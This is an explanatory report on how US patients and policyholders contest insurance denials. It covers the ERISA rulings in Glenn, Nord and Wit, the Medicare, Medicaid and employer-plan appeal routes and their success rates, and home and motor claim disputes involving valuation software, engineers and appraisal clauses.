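The obvious objection is that the insurer deciding the claim may also have to pay it. Wanda Glenn, the claimant in the 2008 case, worked for the retailer Sears and had a serious heart condition. MetLife both ran and insured Sears's disability plan. It paid her for 24 months and encouraged her to apply for federal disability benefits on the ground that she could not do any work. She won those benefits, and MetLife received three-quarters of the backdated money. MetLife then decided she could do a desk job and stopped her payments.

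The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that MetLife had a conflict of interest, but held that this didn't call for a fresh review. A judge must weigh the conflict as one factor, and it can decide the case when the others are closely balanced. It counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if the insurer keeps its claims staff away from its finances or penalises wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. On that reasoning, a target that rewards staff for sticking to a software forecast would presumably count against the insurer, if the patient could prove it existed.

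The Court was partly worried about how many cases federal courts might receive. It cited an estimate that 1.9 million people in ERISA plans had health claims denied each year, while the federal courts received about 257,500 civil cases in total in 2007. The comparison exaggerates the risk because most people whose claims are denied never sue, but it helps explain why the justices didn't want judges to rehear most ERISA denials from scratch.

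Glenn won because of how MetLife handled the evidence. MetLife emphasised one report from a treating doctor that suggested she could work and played down more detailed reports that she couldn't. It didn't give its own experts all of the treating doctors' reports, and it didn't explain why it disagreed with the federal finding that she couldn't work. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for a patient like Ruth. An insurer that sends its reviewer the 14-day forecast but not the therapist's notes has made a similar mistake, and Ruth can show this from the file without proving anyone's motives.

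### How much the treating doctor's opinion counts

Patients often assume that their own doctor's view should outweigh the opinion of someone who has never met them, and some courts used to agree. Kenneth Nord had a desk job at a subsidiary of Black & Decker, the toolmaker, and developed a degenerative disc disease. His doctor and an orthopaedic specialist said the pain left him unable to work. A neurologist who examined him for the company agreed about the disease and the pain, but thought he could do sedentary work if he took medication and walked about between periods of sitting. The company's disability plan refused his claim.

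The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nord under a "treating physician rule", which required a plan to give specific reasons, backed by substantial evidence, for rejecting the treating doctors' opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003). Social Security had such a rule at the time, but Social Security judged all claimants against a uniform federal test, whereas an ERISA claim is likely to depend on the particular plan's wording. The justices added that Congress or the Department of Labor should decide whether the rule would make decisions more accurate.

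Under *Nord*, a plan still can't disregard reliable evidence without a good reason, and a treating doctor's opinion can count as reliable evidence. The ruling as a whole leaves lower courts a good deal of latitude. Health Plan Law, a legal website, reports a 2009 appeal in which the court said that ruling out one possible cause of a claimant's symptoms may not justify a denial if the symptoms are credible and could have another cause. *Weighing Medical Judgments*, a law review article, describes courts that distinguished *Nord* and gave more weight to doctors who had treated the patient than to those who had only reviewed the file.

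*Nord* and *Glenn* were about disability pay, but courts use the same principles for health claims. If the insurer's doctor reads Ruth's notes and explains that she could safely continue with a therapist visiting her at home, a court that defers to the plan would probably uphold the denial, because the reviewer considered her evidence and disagreed with it. If the denial merely repeats the forecast and never mentions the steps or the help she needs to walk, she has a much better case that the insurer disregarded reliable evidence. Her therapist's letter gets no special weight for coming from her therapist, so it needs facts that a reasonable reviewer couldn't ignore.

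### Accepted standards and the Wit case

*Nord* did not settle what happens when the insurer's guideline is wrong about medicine. David Wit and other patients raised that question when they sued UBH in 2014, after it refused to cover treatment for mental illness or addiction. Their plans required care to be consistent with generally accepted standards. The patients argued that UBH's guidelines were stricter than those standards, and that the company had therefore denied claims under a test their plans didn't contain.

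After a ten-day trial, Judge Spero agreed with them in 2019. He found that the guidelines focused on crises and neglected the underlying illness, and that they moved patients to cheaper settings when this was safe, even if treatment there was likely to be less effective. They also ruled out treatment to keep a patient from getting worse. He found that UBH's financial interests had influenced the guidelines. In 2020 he ordered the company to reconsider about 67,000 claims from 50,000 patients, according to The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group that supported the patients in court.

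The Ninth Circuit reversed Spero in March 2022 in a seven-page ruling. It replaced that ruling in January 2023 and again in August 2023, so articles about the case often describe a decision that no longer stands. In the final version, Anello agreed that the plans required treatment to meet accepted standards. But he wrote that they "did not compel UBH to cover all treatment" that met those standards, because a plan could contain other conditions, such as requiring the least costly alternative. He concluded that Spero was wrong to the extent that he had read the plans as promising all such care.

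The mass reconsideration also failed because the class included people whom UBH might have refused under unchallenged parts of the guidelines, or for reasons unrelated to them. A patient who wants a claim reconsidered must offer some evidence that the insurer used a faulty provision and that the provision applied to their own request. When Spero tried to keep the benefits claim alive, the Ninth Circuit ordered him to enter judgment for the company on that claim in *United Behavioral Health v. United States District Court* (2024), acknowledging that it could perhaps have stated its earlier ruling more plainly.

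The appeal judges still left in place the finding that the challenged parts of the guidelines misrepresented accepted standards, and held that Spero could treat the misrepresentation as an abuse of discretion. An employer can write a plan that promises less than good medical practice would provide, but if the plan refers to accepted standards, the insurer has to describe them accurately.

That distinction kept part of the case going. In August 2025 Spero ruled that the patients could no longer argue that UBH had broken the terms of the plans. They could still argue that it had been disloyal and careless in writing the guidelines, Wille reports in *United Behavioral Health Patients' Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*. In February 2026 he permanently barred UBH from using the old guidelines to apply the accepted-standards condition in ERISA plans. For five years, any new criteria it adopts for that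 purpose must reflect the standards accurately. After almost 12 years, the patients had won better rules for future claims, but the order doesn't require UBH to reconsider anyone's past claim. Other cases against the company continue. ArentFox Schiff's *Mental Health Parity* (2025) reports that the same federal district court refused in spring 2025 to throw out two more class actions over its handling of mental health claims.

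Under *Wit*, Ruth would first need to ask which provision the insurer applied. If it used a 14-day benchmark to represent accepted standards, she could argue that the benchmark misstates them, and cite guidelines on recovery from hip fractures. Spero's list of standards includes the principle that the length of treatment depends on the individual, with no fixed limit, but he made that finding about mental health and addiction, so it would be of limited help to her. If her plan also requires the least costly alternative, she could win the argument about standards and still be denied the extra ten days.

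### The case for the contract and the case for the patient

Insurers and employers argue that contract terms must bind because prices were set on the basis of those terms. ERISA doesn't require employers to offer a benefit plan, and the U.S. Supreme Court has stressed that employers have wide freedom in designing one. If courts added benefits afterwards, employers couldn't predict their costs, and some might offer less cover or none. *Ninth Circuit Defers to Plan Design and Administrative Discretion*, by the law firm Proskauer, discusses an earlier *Wit* ruling and describes a balance between covering new mental health treatments and respecting employers' and insurers' authority over what a plan includes.

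They can also point out that treating doctors aren't neutral. A court applying *Nord*, in a passage reproduced by Health Plan Law, notes that a treating doctor may favour the patient in a close case. A nursing home paid by the day has a more direct interest in a longer stay. If the treating side always had the final say, the medical-necessity clause would have no effect.

Clinicians reply that a guideline describes a typical patient, but they have to treat a particular one. Spero's list of accepted standards, probably the clearest statement of this view in the case, requires an assessment that covers many kinds of information about the patient, coordinated treatment of illnesses that occur together, and caution when the right level of care is unclear. Two people with the same broken hip may need very different amounts of help if one of them also has dementia or lives alone. A checklist can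 include only some of these details, and a reviewer who relies on it alone will miss the rest.

The contract argument seems strongest for plain exclusions and day limits. Someone can read a 14-day limit in advance, even if employees rarely get to negotiate it. The argument is weaker for medical necessity, because the contract often refers to accepted medical standards. A therapist who cites those standards is asking the insurer to apply the contract. The standards don't always favour more care. Spero's list also includes treating patients in the least intensive setting that is safe and effective, which an insurer would want too, provided that "effective" still means what it does in the standards.

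Some states set clinical standards by law. Connecticut, Illinois and Rhode Island required insurers to follow the American Society of Addiction Medicine's criteria for addiction treatment, and Texas required its own. Spero found that UBH had violated the law in all four states and had knowingly made false statements to Connecticut regulators about how closely its guidelines matched the criteria. UBH didn't appeal the findings that its guidelines conflicted with state criteria, so that part of the judgment stood through the later reversals. According to The Kennedy Forum, California and other states have since adopted laws that require plans to use guidelines from non-profit clinical associations for mental health and addiction claims. These laws apply to policies that insurers sell in those states, but generally not to self-insured employer plans.

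## How a health insurance denial is appealed

A patient who disagrees with a denial normally has to appeal first to the insurer that issued it. If the insurer refuses again, the type of insurance determines who reviews the case next and whether the patient has to request that review.

| Kind of cover | Time to file the first appeal | Time to decide it, before treatment | Who reviews a second refusal |
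|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 65 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | An independent organisation, automatically |
| Traditional Medicare | 120 days | About 60 days (appeals follow treatment) | A separate contractor, if the patient asks within 180 days |
| Medicaid managed care | 60 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | A state hearing officer, if the patient asks within the state's limit (90 to 120 days) |
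| Marketplace and employer plans | 180 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | An external reviewer, if the patient asks within four months |

The Medicare deadlines come from *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, a guide on Medicare's website, and from CMS's *Medicare Appeals*. Federal regulations set the other deadlines, and some states give patients more time. Employer plans that have changed little since before the Affordable Care Act generally don't have to offer external review.

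### The call between doctors

Before anyone files an appeal, the treating doctor can often ask to speak to the insurer's doctor in what insurers call a "peer-to-peer" review. Some companies contact the treating doctor first. Premier Eye Care, which reviews eye-care requests for health plans, requires its medical director to try to reach the requesting doctor about any medical-necessity denial.

A call can settle in minutes what might take a month on appeal, particularly if the reviewer is missing a fact. For example, a reviewer who learns from Ruth's doctor about the three steps to her front door may approve the extra days during the call. But patients have no general right to a call, and whether one is available usually depends on company policy or the doctor's contract. The insurer's doctor on the call may also be the person who refused the request. A failed call leaves the denial in place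 and generally doesn't extend the appeal deadline, so it's safer to prepare the appeal at the same time.

### Appealing to the insurer

An internal appeal is meant to produce a fresh decision. For employer and marketplace plans, federal rules require a reviewer who did not make the first decision, does not work under the person who did, and does not defer to that decision. If the denial involved medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. The patient can also submit new evidence.

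Medicare Advantage plans follow similar standards. The appeals policy of one insurer, Network Health, calls for review by a practitioner of the same or a similar specialty who took no part in the first decision.

But the second reviewer generally works for the same company, or for a contractor it pays, and applies the same guidelines. The federal rules don't set a minimum time for reading the file. Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D claim failed at this stage and succeeded only with an outside reviewer.

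A patient can ask for an urgent appeal if waiting could seriously endanger their life, health or ability to recover. It helps if the doctor makes the request. A Medicare Advantage plan can refuse a patient's own request for an urgent appeal but must accept a doctor's, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*. Patients with marketplace or employer cover can usually start an urgent external review at the same time as the urgent internal appeal. They can also generally go to external review without waiting for the internal decision if the insurer breaks the appeal rules in a way that matters, such as by missing its deadline.

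### External review

The external reviewer in a private insurance case works for an independent review organisation, a private body accredited for this work. The insurer pays for the review but shouldn't be able to pick a sympathetic reviewer. States typically assign cases at random or in rotation, and a self-insured employer plan that uses the federal process must rotate its cases among at least three organisations. The plan still hires those organisations, so they are less independent of it than if a regulator chose them.

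The reviewer considers the medical question afresh and need not accept the insurer's conclusions, but must apply the terms of the plan. The decision binds the insurer and takes up to 45 days in a standard review or up to 72 hours in an urgent one.

Under the federal process, a denial qualifies if it involves medical judgement, such as whether a treatment is medically necessary or experimental, or what setting or level of care is right. An insurer's retrospective cancellation of a policy also qualifies. A purely contractual denial, such as one based on a flat exclusion of hearing aids, usually doesn't, because an outside doctor would have no medical question to decide.

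A denial can rest on a medical judgement even when the letter cites a contractual limit. The federal regulation gives the example of a plan that covers 30 physical therapy visits, and more if the insurer approves a treatment plan as medically necessary. A patient asks for a 31st visit, the insurer rejects the treatment plan, and the letter gives the reason as "maximum visit limit exceeded". The patient can have an external review because the insurer made a medical judgement when it rejected the treatment plan. Ruth's 14-day limit would work the same way if her plan allowed extra days for patients who needed them, but an external reviewer can't help her if the limit has no exceptions.

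### The Medicare Advantage levels

Medicare Advantage has five levels of appeal, and one request from the patient covers the first two. If the plan upholds any part of its denial, it must send the file to the Independent Review Entity, a company under contract to Medicare. Since May 2026 that company has been C2C Innovative Solutions, which replaced MAXIMUS, according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*. C2C has the same time limits as the plan, and if it rules against the plan, the plan can't ask for a hearing.

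A patient who loses has 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge if the case is worth at least $200 (the 2026 figure). The judge hears testimony and makes a new decision. The losing side then has 60 days to appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council. After that, a patient can take a case worth at least $1,960 to federal court, and may be able to combine claims to reach that minimum.

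Insurers have sometimes kept disputes out of this system by not calling them coverage denials. In a comment to CMS, the American College of Physician Advisors, whose members advise hospitals on coverage, complained that plans were labelling refusals made during a hospital stay "contractual denials" or "payment decisions". A patient can appeal a coverage denial, but a payment dispute may be a matter between the hospital and the plan. CMS responded in April 2025 with a rule, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program*, which says that the appeal rules apply whether the plan refuses before, during or after the care.

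### When cover is about to end

Medicare has a separate fast appeal for patients whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home, because the ordinary appeal is too slow for them. The fast appeal goes directly to an outside body, the Beneficiary and Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (QIO).

*Fast appeals*, another guide on the Medicare website, sets out the timetable. The patient must receive a "Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage" at least two days before cover ends, and must contact the QIO by noon on the day before the end date. The nursing home then gives the patient a detailed explanation of why the plan thinks cover should end. The QIO asks for the patient's view, reads the medical records and decides by close of business the day after it has the information it needs. In Medicare Advantage, the decision should come no later than the date on which care is due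 to end, according to a handout from the Idaho Department of Insurance (2024).

If Ruth has a Medicare Advantage plan and her notice gives day 14 as the end date, she should get the notice by day 12 and must appeal by noon on day 13. Her therapist's note is dated day 13, so someone needs to send it to the QIO within hours. If she wins, the plan must keep paying for as long as she meets the test for coverage. If she stays and loses, she may owe the nursing home for every day after the end date. A hospital patient who appeals in time is better protected, because they owe only their usual share of the cost until noon on the day after the decision.

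Medicare's guidance about late appeals is inconsistent. *Fast appeals* and CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* refer patients who miss the noon deadline to their plan. But in November 2024 CMS revised the notice to reflect new rights for people who contact the QIO late or who have already left. A patient who misses the deadline should probably still call the QIO first.

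### Medicaid hearings

In Medicaid managed care, the patient appeals to the plan once. If the plan denied care as not medically necessary, a clinician with relevant expertise who had no part in that decision must review the denial. If the plan upholds the denial, the patient can ask for a state fair hearing before an impartial official. The patient can see the case file beforehand, bring witnesses and question the plan's witnesses. The official must base the decision on the evidence presented at the hearing, and the decision binds the plan. Some states also offer an independent medical review, which is optional for the patient.

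A Medicaid patient whose plan cuts off care it had already authorised can often keep receiving that care during the appeal. The patient has 60 days to appeal, but the request to continue care usually has to reach the plan within ten days of the notice, or before the cut-off takes effect if that is later. If the patient loses, a state may let the plan recover the cost of the continued care from the patient.

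### Going to court

A court is the last stage for every kind of coverage and is usually the least likely to reconsider the medical question from scratch. In Medicare cases, the judge asks whether substantial evidence supports the government's final decision. In ERISA cases, the judge often defers to the plan and generally considers only the evidence the insurer had when it decided. A patient with an ERISA plan should therefore put everything important into the internal appeal, even if they expect to sue. They must normally finish that appeal before suing, but they don't have to go through external review.

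### How many appeals succeed

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the fullest count, using data that the insurers must send to CMS. In 2024 these insurers made 52.8 million decisions and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about 9% of all denials.

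The 80.7% figure covers the insurers' own reconsiderations. Fast appeals bypass the plan, so the figure presumably excludes disputes like Ruth's over the end of a nursing-home stay.

The overturn rate ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, which also had the second-highest denial rate. In traditional Medicare, by contrast, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in 2022, the latest year with comparable figures, and won only 28.7% of first-level appeals. But traditional Medicare required approval for only a few services, such as routine ambulance trips and procedures that are often cosmetic, so the comparison doesn't show which programme makes better decisions.

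Figures for 2025 come from a different source, the results that a new federal rule made insurers post online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) combines those from the largest companies and reports overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans.

The Medicare Advantage figures of 80.7% and 67% measure different things, so the lower figure does not necessarily show a fall. The 67% figure, for 2025, covers only standard requests at six insurers with 69% of enrolment. Some companies may also have counted external reviews along with internal appeals, since CMS seems to have clarified that point only in early 2026.

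KFF also had to weight the 2025 results by enrolment because insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 9,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, and the other receives 1,000 and reverses 40%. The overturn rate is 85% when calculated from all 10,000 appeals, but 65% when weighted by enrolment. The weighting method alone could therefore produce a gap larger than the real one.

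The differences between the three markets in 2025 are more informative because KFF used the same method for all of them. Medicare Advantage probably has a higher reversal rate partly because its second level of appeal is automatic. Its insurers know that an independent reviewer will see every denial they uphold, whereas Medicaid and marketplace insurers know that many patients will stop after the first appeal. Rates also vary widely within each market. In Medicaid, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials and CVS reversed 22%. No comparable public data exist for self-insured employer plans.

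States publish their own figures on external review. California's Department of Managed Health Care reported that roughly seven in ten people who used its independent medical review in 2023 got the care they wanted. That figure includes cases in which the insurer reversed its denial before the reviewer ruled, so it overstates how often reviewers disagreed with insurers. The figure also covers an unusually persistent group, most of whom had already lost an internal appeal.

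### The inspector general's nursing-home report

The national totals combine different kinds of services, such as a wheelchair and a month in a nursing home. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) obtained more detailed records for June 2024 from 19 Medicare Advantage companies. The companies covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of the programme's enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing homes and similar settings.

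HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers requests for admission to a nursing home for skilled care. Medicare Advantage companies denied 12% of these requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

NaviHealth, the contractor in Frances Walter's case, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The denial rate for skilled care was 40% among people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% among everyone else. The report doesn't establish what part software played in any of these decisions.

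A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the two more expensive kinds of facility. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the results. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
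|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The inspector general concluded that the 95% rate shows insurers refused some patients care they needed. That seems right, although some denials may have been reversed because the appeal supplied records that the first request lacked. KFF suggests that insurers may also expect few appeals and prefer to reverse a denial rather than send it to the independent reviewer, because losing there lowers the plan's quality rating. If so, insurers may be reversing some denials that they still think were correct. Whatever the reason for a reversal, denials delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five or six days.

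AHIP, the insurers' association, said the reports ignored serious concerns about the wide variation in cost and quality among these facilities, according to Connole in a trade newsletter. This is a decent argument for checking requests, but it doesn't explain why the insurers abandoned nearly every nursing-home denial that someone challenged.

### The denials nobody appealed

The 80.7% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all denials, because patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal. Applying it that way would give about 3.3 million wrongful denials in 2024. A doctor's office with limited time will tend to pursue the cases it expects to win, and may drop a request when the insurer has a valid objection or a cheaper treatment would do. Other patients give up good cases because they are too ill, don't know they can appeal, or pay for the care themselves.

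Out of every 1,000 denials in 2024, patients appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93 of those. The appeal data don't show whether the other 885 denials were right. The share of all denials that were reversible could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 would have been upheld on appeal, to 98%, if all 885 would have been reversed.

For the kinds of facility where patients appealed a larger share of denials, a smaller share of appeals succeeded. This is consistent with the idea that people appeal their strongest cases. However, the pattern could easily have another cause, since there are only three kinds of facility and each has different admission rules.

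A random sample avoids the problem because nobody chooses the cases for their strength. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled at random 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and so probably should have been approved. In some cases the insurer had added a requirement of its own, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others it asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

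Combining that 13% with KFF's 2019 appeal rate of 7.5% gives a rough error rate for the denials nobody appealed. Of 1,000 denials, 130 would have been for requests that met the rules, and patients would have appealed 75. If all 75 appeals concerned wrongful denials, 55 wrongful denials would remain among the 925 that nobody appealed, or 6%. If none did, all 130 would remain, or 14%. The error rate among unappealed denials was therefore probably between 6% and 14%, far below that year's overturn rate of more than 80%.

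On the same figures, at least 55 of the 130 wrongful denials, or 42%, went unchallenged. In 2018 the insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed about 86,000 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of that year's denials were also wrong, the insurers wrongly denied about 195,000 requests, more than twice the number they reversed.

These estimates are rough. The sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points and predates the 2024 limits on insurers' own criteria. The inspector general checked whether the request met the rules, whereas an appeal can succeed on evidence submitted later. That difference may explain much of the gap between 13% and 80%.

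A better study would draw a random sample of recent denials that nobody appealed and give the complete medical records to independent clinicians. They would judge whether the denial was right given the file the insurer had, and whether the patient qualified for the care. Estimating an error rate of around 13% to within three percentage points takes about 480 cases. Separate estimates for nursing homes, or for decisions made with software, would require that many cases in each group.

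Researchers can't yet draw such a sample from public data. The inspector general has recommended that CMS regularly collect records of individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, but CMS has not explicitly accepted or rejected the idea. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

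## Home and motor claims: adjusters, engineers and appraisal

Home and motor insurance in the United States has no general equivalent of external review. An owner who thinks the insurer has underpaid for a damaged roof or a wrecked car has to rely on the insurer's own staff, a clause in the policy, a regulator or a court. The owner usually starts by trying to persuade the adjuster, an employee or contractor of the insurer who investigates the damage and decides or recommends what to pay.

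### Where software comes in

| Use | What the software does | Who normally signs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair estimate | Prices each item of work from a database of labour and material costs | An adjuster |
| Vehicle valuation | Finds similar cars for sale and adjusts their prices | An adjuster, often relying on a vendor's report |
| Damage photos | Picks out damaged parts and drafts an estimate | An adjuster, or sometimes nobody if the insurer simply pays |
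| Fraud flag | Scores a claim for signs of fraud or complexity | Nobody signs the flag; an adjuster or investigator decides the claim |
| Aerial images | Rates the condition of a roof or garden | An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover |

A repair estimate depends heavily on the work the adjuster enters into the estimating program. If the adjuster enters a patch of 20 shingles when the whole roof needs replacing, the program will produce an accurate price for the wrong job, so it makes sense for an owner to check the list of work before disputing prices. Photos rarely show bent metal behind a bumper or wet insulation behind a wall, so a repairer often has to ask for more money once work begins.

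When a car would cost too much to repair relative to its worth, insurers treat it as a "total loss" and generally owe its actual cash value, roughly what it would have sold for just before the crash. State Farm's valuations included a "typical negotiation adjustment", which lowers the advertised prices of similar cars on the assumption that buyers haggle. On 24 April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, ruled 10–7 that about 90,000 Tennessee policyholders could not challenge the adjustment as a class. According to Bongat (2026), in *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*, the Sixth Circuit is the sixth federal appeals court to block a class action in this kind of dispute.

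The trial court thought it could estimate each owner's loss with a simple calculation. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026), the majority held that this would deprive State Farm of its right to show that it paid particular owners a fair price. The ruling did not decide whether the adjustment is fair, but an owner who wants to contest it may now have to do so alone, and for too small a sum to interest a lawyer.

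Other group claims have got further. In February 2026, a North Carolina federal court let a proposed class action over wrecked cars proceed (Patti, 2026, *State Farm Unit Can't Escape Undervalued Vehicle Dispute*). In July 2025, a California federal court certified a class of nearly 200,000 homeowners who allege that State Farm systematically underpaid them (Patti, 2025, *Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit*).

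### Fraud flags and Huskey v. State Farm

A fraud flag can lead to more questions, more paperwork and a longer wait, though it is not itself a denial. The owner may never learn of the flag, and has no denial to challenge while the insurer is still investigating.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, filed a claim for hail damage with State Farm. She says the company repeatedly delayed assessing her house, made her provide extra information and declined to pay part of the claim. In December 2022 she sued in federal court in Illinois (*Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*), alleging that State Farm's software uses data that stand in for race to separate suspicious or complicated "high touch" claims from straightforward "low touch" ones. State Farm denies discriminating.

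The plaintiff's lawyers in a lawsuit against State Farm relied on a survey of more than 800 of the company's policyholders in six Midwestern states, NPR Illinois (2022) reports. The lawsuit alleges that State Farm was 39% more likely to ask Black homeowners for additional information. Such a survey can show that people reported different treatment, but not whether a program, an adjuster or some difference between the claims caused it.

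In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but allowed one under the Fair Housing Act to continue, finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly connected the disparities to State Farm's methods. At that stage a judge takes the factual allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the software was biased. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that in February 2024 neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools at issue existed, and State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued.

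### What an engineer can settle

An engineer's role in a property claim is similar to a treating clinician's in a health claim. The engineer can say whether wind or water caused the damage, but the policy determines which of those causes the insurer covers.

Suppose a hurricane damages Daniel's house, and repairs will cost $60,000. His policy covers wind but not flood, and he pays the first $3,000 of any loss. An engineer divides the damage into three parts.

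| Damage | Cost | Engineer's finding | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof and bedrooms | $30,000 | Wind opened the roof and rain came in | Covered |
| Ground floor | $20,000 | Floodwater | Excluded |
| Stairwell wall | $10,000 | Rain from above and floodwater from below | Depends on the wording |

The insurer accepts that wind damaged the roof and bedrooms, but its software prices the work at $18,000. After the $3,000 deduction it pays Daniel $15,000. The engineer's report helps him argue for more work on the roof. It can't get him anything for the ground floor, however good it is, because the engineer agrees that floodwater did the damage. (He might recover that money if he had separate flood insurance.)

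Daniel's claim for the wall is harder because many American home policies exclude any loss to which flood contributed, even if a covered cause contributed too. Under such a clause, he could prove that rain caused most of the damage and still receive nothing, although some states limit how far insurers can rely on these clauses. If his policy has no such clause, a court might ask which cause was the main one, and the engineer's opinion could win him the $10,000.

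The insurer often chooses and pays the engineer, so Daniel may want a report of his own. It should record physical evidence, such as the height of the waterline and where the roof lifted, and identify the cause of each area of damage. A report that attributes all the damage to "the storm" would be nearly useless, since the storm brought both wind and flood.

Legislators sometimes set the technical standard themselves. California homeowners have argued with insurers over whether a house still standing after a wildfire is contaminated by smoke. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara advances major consumer protection package to Governor's desk* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1795, that would set enforceable standards for inspecting, testing and restoring such homes and require special training for adjusters handling these claims. On 15 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed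 laws creating smoke-testing standards, according to *Newsom, in Altadena, Signs Laws to Strengthen Wildfire Recovery System* (2026). Two weeks later, LAist's *Newsom vetoes insurance-claim bills* (2026) reported that he had vetoed other bills sponsored by victims of the Los Angeles fires.

### Reinspection and appraisal

The cheapest step is to ask the insurer to inspect again, preferably with a different adjuster and with the owner's contractor present. The contractor can lift a shingle and show the adjuster the damage, which may settle the dispute faster than letters. For a wrecked car, the owner can ask for the valuation report and check the mileage, the model and the comparison cars. If the report omits an options package, that is easy to prove. The insurer can still refuse to change its offer.

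If the two sides can't agree on a figure, the policy may contain an appraisal clause. Most American home policies have one, and so do many motor policies. The details vary, but under a typical clause:

1. Either side demands appraisal in writing, and each names an appraiser.
2. The two appraisers choose an umpire, or ask a court to appoint one if they can't agree.
3. Each appraiser values the loss, and they send any differences to the umpire.
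4. A figure that any two of the three sign becomes the amount of the loss.

Each side pays its own appraiser and half of the umpire's fee. Daniel's appraiser puts the wind damage to the roof and bedrooms at $30,000, and the insurer's puts it at $20,000. Daniel's appraiser and the umpire sign an award of $28,000. After the deduction, the insurer owes $25,000, which is $10,000 more than it paid. If Daniel's appraiser charges $2,000 and the umpire $1,500, Daniel ends up $7,250 better off. If only $2,000 had been in dispute, his $2,750 in fees would have exceeded the most he could win.

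Daniel usually can't use appraisal to settle whether the policy covers the stairwell wall. The clause gives the panel power over the "amount of loss", and its members are chosen because they know what repairs cost. Whether the flood exclusion applies is a question for a court, because it depends on what the contract means. The panel could value the wall at $10,000 and the insurer could still decline to pay for it.

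Cause is hard to separate from either valuation or cover, because an appraiser can hardly price wind damage without deciding which damage the wind did. In a 2009 hail case, *State Farm Lloyds v. Johnson*, the Texas Supreme Court sent a dispute to appraisal even though the two sides disagreed about how much of the roof the hail had damaged. Courts elsewhere have differed on how far appraisers may decide cause, particularly where the insurer denies that a covered event caused any of the damage. Asking the panel to list its figures separately for each area and cause helps, because a later ruling on cover then doesn't require a second valuation.

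### Regulators and bad-faith suits

An owner can also complain to the state insurance department. The department can make the insurer respond and can enforce the rules on deadlines, explanations and fair handling, but it generally won't decide which of two engineers is right. A complaint is most useful when the insurer has missed a deadline, ignored a document or failed to give a reason.

In a bad-faith suit, the owner argues that the insurer decided the claim wrongly and handled it unreasonably. Tests and remedies differ by state, but the court may award more than the policy would have paid. An insurer that relied on an engineer's careful report often has a good defence even if the report was mistaken, because the insurer had a genuine reason to dispute the claim.

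An insurer may have a weaker defence against a bad-faith claim if it relied on software. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that an erroneous and unreasonable denial based on AI output, with little or no human review, might be evidence of bad faith. The article gives the view of a law firm that advises policyholders, and the case it discusses concerns health insurance. Policyholders would also first have to obtain the insurer's records. The argument still seems sound where an adjuster didn't read contrary evidence in the file.

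### Aerial images and lost renewals

An insurer can also decline to renew a policy because of a photograph taken from a plane, drone or satellite, which may make a sound roof look bad. Appraisal doesn't help the owner here, because there is no loss to put a value on.

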